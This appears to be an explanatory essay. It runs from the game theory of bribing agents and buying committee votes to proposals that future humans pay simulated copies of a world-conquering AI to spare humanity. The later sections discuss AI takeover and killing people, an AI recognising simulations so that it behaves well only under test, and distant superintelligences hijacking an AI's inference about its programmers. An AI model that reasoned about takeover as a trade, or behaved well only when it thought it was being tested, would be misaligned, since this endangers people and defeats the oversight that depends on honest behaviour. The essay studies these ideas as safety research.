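Copies can do better because holding out is a policy they all share. Suppose the three equal customers from the first example are copies and, before learning her place in the order, each chooses the lowest payment she will accept.

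| Lowest payment the customers accept | What the monopolist does | Average result per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signs them up for nothing | −10 |
| 10 | Pays two customers 10 each | −3.33 |
| 15 | Gives up, and the rival enters | 0 |

A customer who asks for 10 counts only her own loss. Two signatures cost the three customers 30 in total, so customers following a policy of counting everyone's loss would ask for 15 per signature. The monopolist would then have to pay 30 to earn 24. Director and Levi's argument therefore holds again for customers who reason as a group, even though the rival needs more than one of them.

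This works only if the customers can keep to the policy. After one has refused, each of the other two would gain by secretly accepting 11 if she thought the other would sign too. Ordinary customers have no particular reason to think their restraint is evidence of anyone else's.

### When the money runs out

A principal with a budget of 100 can bribe only 11 of the 100 agents at a price of 8.9 each, and the other 89 go on contributing. Each bribed agent gets 17.8, counting what it still receives from the contributors, and each contributor gets 7.8. The principal has spent 97.9 to destroy gains of 97.9, and that money is wasted if it wanted the whole project to collapse.

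Later agents who know the budget can foresee this. They know the principal will never reach them, so they have no reason to give up on the project in advance. The early agents therefore can't assume that everyone else will take the money anyway, which was the belief that persuaded the monopolist's customers to sign for nothing. Foresight works against a principal that can't afford to finish, although it helps one that everyone knows can.

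Someone who wants to protect a group can also try to use up the principal's budget. In *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots*, Parkes, Tylkin and Xia propose giving some citizens ballots that don't count but that a vote buyer can't distinguish from real ones. Decoy holders know their ballots don't count, and are happy to sell them, both for the money and to protect the election. The buyer can afford only so many ballots, so each decoy he buys leaves him less money for real ones.

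Parkes and colleagues found in simulations that a small number of decoys, growing in proportion to the number of ballots the buyer could afford, could reduce his chance of changing the result to less than 1 percent. The buyer knows roughly how each citizen is likely to vote and prefers to buy from likely opponents, so the best arrangement gives them more decoys. Distributing decoys at random doesn't help against a buyer with a small budget if each decoy replaces a real ballot, because it also makes the real vote less reliable.

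### Buying a committee

Vote buying is a clearer test of whether order helps the payer, because economists have calculated the cost both ways. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a committee whose members all prefer that a proposal fail. In the main example, each member's dislike of the proposal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that member knows the amount. A buyer publicly promises bribes for votes in favour. She wants the proposal to be certain to pass, even in the equilibrium that is worst for her.

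Suppose there are three members and two votes are enough. If the buyer bribes only two, each knows that the other's vote will make his own decisive. She has to pay them 1 each, in case one of them dislikes the proposal that much. If she bribes all three, a member's vote is decisive only when exactly one of the others votes in favour. Let v be the dislike below which members accept. A member who dislikes the proposal by exactly v then expects a vote in favour to cost him

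v × 2v(1 − v).

This is largest when v is 2/3, where it equals 8/27. A bribe slightly above 8/27 therefore makes everyone accept, and the total cost is about 0.89 instead of 2. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that, in general, a buyer who can pay enough members should bribe at least about 50 percent more of them than she needs. The exception is a vote that must be unanimous, because every member is then decisive, like the large customer in Chen and Zápal's market, and the buyer has to pay each one the full 1.

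Now suppose the members vote in a known order and can see the earlier votes. The buyer still makes all her offers before voting begins, rather than approaching members one at a time. If she needs m votes out of n, the cheapest successful plan pays every member 1/(n − m + 1). In the three-member committee, that is 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, so sequential voting costs the buyer more.

The order of voting has the opposite effect in large committees. The table shows the results of Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formulas for committees that decide by simple majority.

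| Members | Total cost if they vote at once | Total cost if they vote in order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 1.30 | 1.80 |
| 23 | 1.98 | 1.92 |
| 101 | 4.04 | 1.98 |

When members vote in order, the early ones can take the money and rely on the later ones to defeat the proposal. This saves the buyer the most when there are many early voters and many later ones. As a majority-rule committee grows, the buyer's cost approaches 2 if members vote in order but increases without limit if they all vote at once.

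These members treat each other's votes as independent. If the three were instead copies who vote at the same time, they would choose one level of dislike above which any of them refuses. At a bribe just above 8/27, their best rule would be for each to accept only when their own dislike is below about 0.2, and the proposal would pass about 11 percent of the time. To make them all accept whatever their dislike, the buyer would have to pay each about 0.64, or 1.9 in total, which is more than twice what she would pay members who reason separately.

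The order of offers can also matter when there is a second buyer. According to Louis-Sidois and Musolff, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) assume that legislators care about how they vote but not about whether their vote changes the result. They find that a buyer who moves first bribes a large coalition to make it expensive for an opponent to respond. For example, suppose nine legislators have no preference of their own, five votes are needed, and the opponent will spend up to 10. If the first buyer bribes only five legislators, the opponent has to win back just one, so the first buyer must pay each of them 10, for a total of 50. If the first buyer bribes all nine, the opponent has to win back five, so 2 each is enough, for a total of 18.

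Dal Bó (2007) showed that a single buyer may be able to capture a committee for almost nothing. As Louis-Sidois and Musolff explain, she promises a large bribe to any member whose vote is decisive and a tiny one to members whose votes are not. Voting in favour is then better for each member whatever the others do. If more members accept than she needs, nobody is decisive and she doesn't pay the large bribe. She must be able to see exactly how everyone voted, and members must believe that she could pay. In the three-member committee, both supporters are decisive if the vote is two to one, so she needs a budget of slightly more than 2. The equal bribes of 8/27 cost her more than the tiny bribes, but they require less than half that budget.

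Dal Bó's scheme is much less effective against copies, for the same reason that the bribe for a lone defector is. If all three always accept, none is ever decisive, and they get a proposal they dislike and almost no money. Their best policy is to accept only when their dislike is below about 0.41. The proposal then passes about 36 percent of the time, and the buyer, who expected to pay almost nothing, pays about 0.59 on average.

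## Simulators who pay the agents they simulate

A simulator can try to influence an agent it will never meet, unlike the principals in the last two sections, who rewarded agents they could reach. It runs a copy of the agent in an artificial world and rewards the copy for behaving as the simulator wants. The original will never be rewarded, but it may behave the same way if it can't tell whether it is the copy.

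Most of the writing on this idea concerns an AI that has taken control of the world and is deciding whether to let humans live. The people in that world have nothing left to offer it, but people in a world where AI went well could simulate the AI and reward the simulated copies that spare humans.

### Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson posted an early version of this idea to a mailing list in 2007. He imagined that in 2040 people build either a friendly AI or a rogue one whose only goal is to calculate a number, C, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect.

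In 2007, Nelson suggested making a public promise. If a friendly AI came first, he would later ask it to build a copy of a rogue AI and give the copy every reason to think it was the original in 2040. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished calculating. If it rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI would have read the promise on the internet and couldn't be sure whether it was the original or the copy.

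He also suggested a more flexible promise. If things went well, he would later ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best in 2007, and then keep that promise as if he had made it.

A reader later worked out when the AI would do better to ignore all this. Let B be its chance of finishing the calculation if it uses the whole Earth, G its chance if it leaves people alone, and N the chance that it is not in a simulation. An AI that ignores the promise can succeed only if it is the original, so ignoring the promise is better only if

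B × N > G.

If using the whole Earth would raise an agent's chance of success from 98 to 99 percent, a little over a 1 percent chance of being in a simulation is enough to deter it.

Another reader thought the AI could escape if, before looking at the outside world, it rewrote itself so that it couldn't understand such promises. The simulators would then find that their copy had committed first. This is another commitment race, and the rewriting helps only if the simulators make an exception for such AIs. If they switch those copies off like any others, the same inequality applies.

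Nelson picked an AI that is easy to satisfy. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, the usual example of a powerful AI with worthless goals, could always use another planet to make more. It may also care only about paperclips outside any simulation, in which case nothing inside a simulation can reward it.

*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post on Nelson's blog, acknowledges a precursor in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. Elga imagined a Dr. Evil who is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him, which has exactly the same experiences. They will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, though he wasn't entirely comfortable with this. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not have surrendered.

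Nelson also listed ways his plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world was real. It might have a basic goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, even when giving in would serve its other goals. He thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying, given the stakes.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discusses the idea under the name "anthropic capture". *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly and argues that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence, and that this simulation is nested inside an unknown number of others. An AI that passed one test therefore could not rule out that it was still being tested.

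### Ten planets for one

The best-known criticism of such hopes is *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, a 2022 essay by Nate Soares (user name So8res), who developed FDT with Yudkowsky. Soares responds to the suggestion that an AI might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons. Some people expect this because they think that agents following logical decision theories, a family that includes FDT and UDT, are friendly to one another.

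Soares replies that these agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. In his example, someone puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, then lets the agent take either or both. The contents don't depend on any prediction, so the agent takes both.

So an AI will spare people only if it gains more than it loses. Soares argued that nobody could get half the universe from an AI by offering its simulated copies less than half a universe, or by paying them with resources the AI gave up. He accepted that some copies of an AI may be in simulations, but saw no particular reason to expect their simulators to reward them for being nice to humans.

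In 2024 David Matolcsi tried to supply that reason. He asks an AI that has taken over for one planet and offers it ten in return. The ten planets would come from worlds where people kept control. Suppose people build a superintelligent AI that shares their goals and spread through space with its help. They then use a small part of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build such an AI, to see what happens when an AI with other goals takes over.

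The simulators want this AI to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise to leave people alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and it is not allowed to try to find out. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe.

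Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give it two planets for permanently leaving some people alive and free, and up to ten more for improvements to Earth that people welcomed.

Nelson's plan to switch off a disobedient copy is hard to classify as a threat or an offer, because the copy would not have existed otherwise. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to end up glad that someone created it, so one that refuses the deal would probably still get a computer to run on. His reasons are partly moral, but he also suspects that a smart AI would not give in to threats. An AI that wants paperclips loses nothing by being simulated and gains 10 planets if its copy cooperates, so for that AI his proposal is an offer.

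### What the payers need

Let p be the AI's credence that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing people gains it 10 planets if it is, and costs it one planet if it isn't. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare them if

10p > 1 − p,

which means that p must be more than 1/11.

This seems to suggest that the simulators could succeed by running enough copies. To see why that is misleading, give each way history might go a weight. The weight can be a probability or, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the share of physical reality in which events turn out that way. Let w be the total weight of worlds where people succeed and can pay, and 1 − w the weight of worlds where the AI takes over. If each paying world runs n simulations and pays R planets in each, a policy of sparing people brings the AI w × n × R planets on average and costs it 1 −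 w. The total payment in each paying world, nR, must therefore exceed

(1 − w)/w.

If w is 1/1000, the total must be more than 999 planets. The table shows three ways to pay 1,000.

| Simulations in each paying world | Planets paid in each simulation | AI's credence that it is in one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

In every row, the AI just barely prefers to spare people. Running more simulations makes it more confident that it is in one, but also divides the payment among more copies, and the two effects cancel. In the last row, the AI is almost certain that it is in a simulation, but by sparing people it would give up a small chance of a whole planet in exchange for a thousandth of a planet.

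These credences weight each possibility by how many copies of the AI it contains, which is one of the two methods described in the discussion of threats that nobody sends. Under the other method, the AI's credence stays at 0.1 percent however many copies the simulators run. If the AI then counts only the planets its own copy would receive, it accepts the offer in the top row and rejects the one in the middle row. A payer who doesn't know how the AI reasons would therefore be safer making one large payment than many small ones.

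The number of copies also matters to an AI with limited wants. An AI that mainly wants to survive gives up very little by leaving people alone, so a high credence that its survival depends on a simulator could be enough to persuade it to do so. Matolcsi hoped to get more from such an AI by having the simulators guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals. If it merely left people alone, its chance of survival would be 50 percent, and if it did neither, at most 25 percent.

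Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who mostly agreed with Matolcsi, pointed out that for many AIs the payers wouldn't need to run simulations. They could predict what an AI would have done and pay for whatever it values, without creating a simulated world whose inhabitants might suffer. An FDT agent would respond to this as it responds to Newcomb's predictor. A CDT agent would ignore the payment, because its choice can causally affect the payers only if it is in a simulation. Matolcsi kept the simulations because he didn't want the plan to depend on the AI's decision theory.

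### How lucky the payers would have to be

Soares doubted that enough worlds would be able to pay. He argued that someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of success shouldn't conclude that people succeed in 20 percent of the worlds that branch off from today. The difficulty of the problem may already have determined the outcome in almost all of those worlds, and the 20 percent may only reflect our ignorance of what that outcome is.

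He gave the example of a world that is 75 lucky coin flips away from success. The weight w is then 2⁻⁷⁵, and the payers would need about 4 × 10²² planets to save one Earth in each doomed world. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about 15 billion reachable galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, the payers would have to hand over about 25 planets for every star they could reach.

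Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that chance events have had more time to affect the outcome than this suggests. Small physical accidents determine which children people conceive. Suppose that one such accident, decades ago, could have produced another researcher who would have raised the probability of success by one in ten billion. Then w is far greater than 2⁻⁷⁵, even if people fail in every other world. A weight of one in ten billion would require about ten billion planets, and our galaxy alone has at least 100 billion stars.

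Soares agreed that 75 coin flips could change a great deal if they started 50 years ago. But he thought people from worlds that split off so long ago would have many other doomed worlds to care about, and less reason to single out ours.

Sparing people may also mean giving up much more than one planet. If the AI could have used Earth as a factory, leaving it habitable might delay the AI's expansion into space. Ord estimates that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in 5 billion of everything reachable. Matolcsi thinks the loss could be as much as one part in 100 million if alien civilisations are expanding towards us.

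He thinks people would readily set aside one part in 10 million of their resources for these payments. With a year's delay and the higher estimate of its cost, that budget covers the deal only if w is more than 1/11. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, guessed that the delay would be closer to a month, which would lower the threshold to about 0.8 percent. Both thresholds are far above one in ten billion, so the plan depends heavily on people having a fair chance of success or being willing to pay much more.

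### Paying simulated agents not to cooperate

A principal could use the same method to stop agents from cooperating. Each of the 100 exact copies in the earlier example loses 8.9 when the whole group stops contributing. Suppose the principal can't reach them, but simulates groups like theirs and rewards each simulated agent for holding back. If an agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is in a simulation, and counts the loss only if it isn't, the reward must be more than

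0.9 × 8.9 / 0.1 = 80.1.

If the agent counts losses inside the simulation too, the reward must exceed 89.

| Credence in being in a simulation | Reward must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 |
| 10% | 80.1 |
| 1% | 881.1 |
| 0.1% | 8,891.1 |

This saves the principal money only if the agents overestimate their chance of being in a simulation. If their credence of 10 percent is accurate, there is one simulated group for every nine real ones. Paying 80.1 to each of 100 simulated agents then costs 8,010, or 890 for each real group, the same as bribing the real agents directly. The principal might still use this method to influence agents it can't pay directly, such as those in another part of the universe.

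As with imagined threats, the agents also have to work out what the principal wants.

### Whether the survivors would pay

People who have survived and spread through space are in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker at the cash machine. They are already safe, and paying would only make them poorer. An AI in a doomed world has to predict whether they will pay anyway.

Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, argued that nobody alive today can bind those people. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one part in 100 million of his money on action figures. Dai wasn't persuaded, because an extra dollar means little to a rich person, but people who want to fill the universe with happy lives would have a use for every planet, so giving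 up even a tiny fraction would be a real sacrifice.

Another participant asked how Dai could say this, given that UDT agents keep such promises without binding themselves. Dai replied that he no longer fully endorsed UDT. He said that if his future self followed something like it, that would be because it seemed right at the time, not because of an earlier commitment.

A different commenter argued that a young AI would put the chance of payment at one half, because it couldn't tell what the survivors would do, and would still want the deal. An offer of 10 planets would then be worth 5 on average, and the credence the AI needs would rise from 1/11 to 1/6. If it thinks the chance of payment is only 1 percent, it needs a credence of about 91 percent. Doubts about the payers therefore rule out the deal only if they are severe, and payers who expected such doubts could offer more.

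The deal is also reasonable for people who don't yet know which world they will end up in. If the payers offer the minimum, (1 − w)/w planets, then across all worlds people give up one planet for each Earth they save, whatever w is. Someone who would trade a distant planet for Earth and everyone on it should therefore favour the deal in advance. Once she learns that she is in a lucky world, that reason to pay still applies only if she has committed to the deal, follows an updateless policy, or cares about people in the unlucky worlds.

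Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, objected that the deal gives humanity no more in total. It only moves planets from worlds where people won to worlds where they lost, which he thought would probably be a mistake. He argued that someone who wants more people to experience survival could more easily simulate a safe Earth directly. Matolcsi replied that most people don't think like this when they worry about AI killing their families, and would give up a lot to prevent it.

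Buck Shlegeris, also an AI safety researcher, thought it wiser to commit only to considering the plan carefully later, because unnecessarily strong commitments could be dangerous if others exploit them. Matolcsi came to agree that nobody should promise specific actions until people understand acausal blackmail better. Holding back such promises is more prudent for the payers, but it gives the AI less to rely on.

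Greenblatt proposed widening the group of payers to include all civilisations that don't yet know how well they will handle AI. They could adopt a policy under which those that succeed bail out those that fail, including those on other planets. If evolved life keeps control in 1 percent of worlds and spends a millionth of its resources on this, the payments come to one part in 100 million of the resources across all worlds. That would be just enough to cover a year's delay at the higher estimate.

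Soares compared this to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who tries to join an insurance pool for cancer. Healthy people might donate to him but wouldn't insure him. Greenblatt replied that people would want to join such a pool as children, before anyone knew who would smoke. Soares thought our civilisation already looked less competent than others would, so it would have to depend on their charity. He also worried that similar civilisations would tend to fail together, leaving few able to pay.

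### Counter-simulations

One critic of Matolcsi's plan suggested that an AI that has taken over could simulate its own early life so many times that its younger self would expect to be in one of those simulations instead of one that people run. If people succeed in only a few worlds, such AIs would have far more resources for running simulations than people would. Nelson's 2007 list of weaknesses already included the possibility that an AI following EDT would create many copies of itself.

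This doesn't help an AI that wants as many planets as possible. Suppose that w is 1/1000, and that each paying world runs 100 simulations and pays 10 planets in each, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Now suppose each victorious AI also runs 1,000 simulations of its younger self and pays nothing in them. The young AI's credence that it is in a human simulation falls from 9.1 percent to about 0.01 percent, and its credence that it is the original falls by the same factor, from about 91 percent to 0.1 percent. It is still about ten times as likely to be the original as to be in a human simulation, and the stakes are still ten planets against one, so sparing people remains slightly better.

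The victorious AI could reward its copies for refusing the human offer, but the reward would be planets it already owned and would have used for the same purpose. Soares had made a similar argument against people who hoped to reward an AI with what it had given them, and it applies equally well to an AI rewarding its copies.

Counter-simulations might work for an AI that mainly wants its own survival. It could conquer the universe and then grant eternal life to every copy of its younger self that had tried to do the same. Matolcsi admitted he didn't know how to reason about this strategy. He thought such an AI would still spare people, because doing so takes few resources and protects it in case people are running the simulation. But it would have less reason to hand power to a successor that shares human goals.

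### Rival payers

Simulators with other aims could also reward the AI for doing something else with Earth, and where demands conflict, the AI can satisfy only one of them. If people offer a total of 1,000 planets for sparing Earth and a rival with the same weight offers 1,001 for destroying it, an AI that wants planets will destroy it.

Matolcsi thinks people would usually win such a contest. Many of them value Earth far more than an ordinary planet, while most other simulators would value it no more than other matter and have no reason to offer extra for it. A rival could outbid people without giving up much only if it also cared specifically about Earth. Rivals' offers don't always conflict, either, since an AI might collect from several of them by building something they all want.

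One reader asked whether the argument would also require people to be kind to crows. In some other history, crows might have become the dominant species, and their descendants might now be rewarding simulated humans who treat crows well. Matolcsi doubted it, because no crow tens of millions of years ago hoped that winners would protect losers. People alive now do hope for this, and some of them might live to become simulators who give such rewards.

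Competition is a bigger problem for his plan to get an AI that cares about survival to hand over everything. If simulations can easily influence such an AI, other simulators can use them too, and they will outbid one another until no bargain is left. Greenblatt therefore considered this part of the plan a distraction. Another commenter thought that an AI which accepted such arguments would be too easy to exploit to ever take over the world. That may be true of an AI that responds to any story about simulators, but an AI that spares people for a reward it has good reason to expect is making an ordinary, beneficial trade.

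The AI could also become so uncertain about who might be simulating it, and why, that it ignores every possible simulator. Matolcsi considered this possible but unlikely, since he thought the descendants of Earth's inhabitants would be obvious candidates for simulating Earth at exactly this moment in history.

### Simulating the right AI

The payers would also have to decide which AIs to simulate. One AI might want paperclips and another might want giant gold obelisks, and the payers wouldn't know which had taken over elsewhere. A critic supposed that it takes 100 bits of information to describe an AI's goals, so there could be about 10³⁰ AIs with different goals. If each paying world had to simulate all of them and offer each 10 planets, it would run out of planets almost immediately.

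Matolcsi replied that each paying world can choose a few AIs at random. Suppose there are K equally likely kinds of AI. Each kind takes over in worlds with a total weight of (1 − w)/K and receives 1/K of the payments on average. K cancels out, so the total payment must still exceed (1 − w)/w.

This works only if the payers choose each kind of AI about as often as it really arises. If nine tenths of their payments go to AIs that never take over anywhere, they have to pay ten times as much in total, which is more than 9,990 planets when w is 1/1000.

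Soares thought that choosing accurately would be extremely hard. When a gas released from one corner of a room has spread out, its molecules can only be in an arrangement that could have developed from that starting point. Someone who looked at the room and tried to invent a plausible arrangement would almost always choose one that could never have arisen. Similarly, simulators who invent worlds might produce an enormous variety that never occur naturally, so almost none would contain the AI they wanted to influence.

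Matolcsi answered that the AI can't tell natural worlds from invented ones either. Suppose that people succeed half the time and run two simulations whenever they do. An AI that knows only this should be two thirds confident that it is in a simulation. Learning more about its world, such as the strength of gravity or the name of the person who built the AI, shouldn't change that confidence if the details are equally surprising in a real world and a simulated one.

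After the two discussed the matter privately, Soares conceded that the simulators don't have to invent a world. They can find a distant planet where life is evolving naturally, wait until its inhabitants build a dangerous AI, and see what it does. But he still thought it would be hard to fool a superintelligence with an invented world. He thought humanity's best chance after a takeover might be an ordinary sale, in which the AI keeps copies of human minds and sells them to aliens it meets in space. Some aliens might buy them out of kindness, but others might have different motives.

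An AI could use the simulators' moral limits to work out whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi refuses to simulate an AI that would be constantly miserable, so such an AI might conclude that it is in the real world and can safely kill everyone. He accepts this risk. He also concedes that the simulators might have nothing acceptable to offer an AI that wanted something atrocious.

### A young AI and a later promise

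Greenblatt noted that sparing people would set the AI back most during its takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be good at predicting what successful humans in another world would do. If it would make the same prediction whether or not those humans would really pay, their willingness to pay has no influence on it. As the AI gets smarter, it can predict them better, but it may also get better at working out whether it is in a simulation. The plan needs a period when the AI can model the payers but can't yet tell whether they are simulating it, and nobody knows whether there would be one.

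Publishing the offer in advance may help. Nelson expected a rogue AI to read his promise, and Matolcsi wrote mainly to give a future AI evidence that some people really want to pay. A published offer is weak evidence about distant descendants, but the AI can at least learn from it what those descendants might reward.

An AI that could recognise a simulation might spare the simulated people, collect its payment in planets, and still kill real people. Another reader of Nelson's proposal recalled a similar case, in which some carmakers installed engine software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Matolcsi thinks the simulators could keep the AI from recognising a simulation, since they would control everything it sees and could use real planets under a false sky.

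Even an AI that accepted the deal might kill many people. If it were racing to take over before someone stopped it, it might value a slightly better chance of winning the whole universe more than the planets it would forfeit by killing them.

### Distant superintelligences

Yudkowsky describes a hostile version in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. Suppose people design an AI to do what its programmers really want. The AI can't observe those wishes directly, so it infers them from whatever seems the most likely cause of the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of this AI and control the programmers in every simulation. If it runs 99 copies for each real AI, the real one should be 99 percent confident that the superintelligence controls its programmers, and it might start doing what the simulated programmers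 want.

Here the number of simulations matters a lot, because the AI acts on the most likely explanation of what it sees instead of adding up planets. The superintelligence therefore doesn't have to reward the AI. It only needs enough computing power to run the copies, which may be little to give up for control of another civilisation's future. It would do even better if the AI expected the copies without anyone having to run them.

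The attack works only if the local AI thinks about distant superintelligences in enough detail to predict what they would do. Yudkowsky recommends building AIs that don't think about them, at least until people can make an AI that is safe to leave entirely to its own judgement. An AI built this way would probably ignore Matolcsi's offer too, since it would never consider who might be simulating it.
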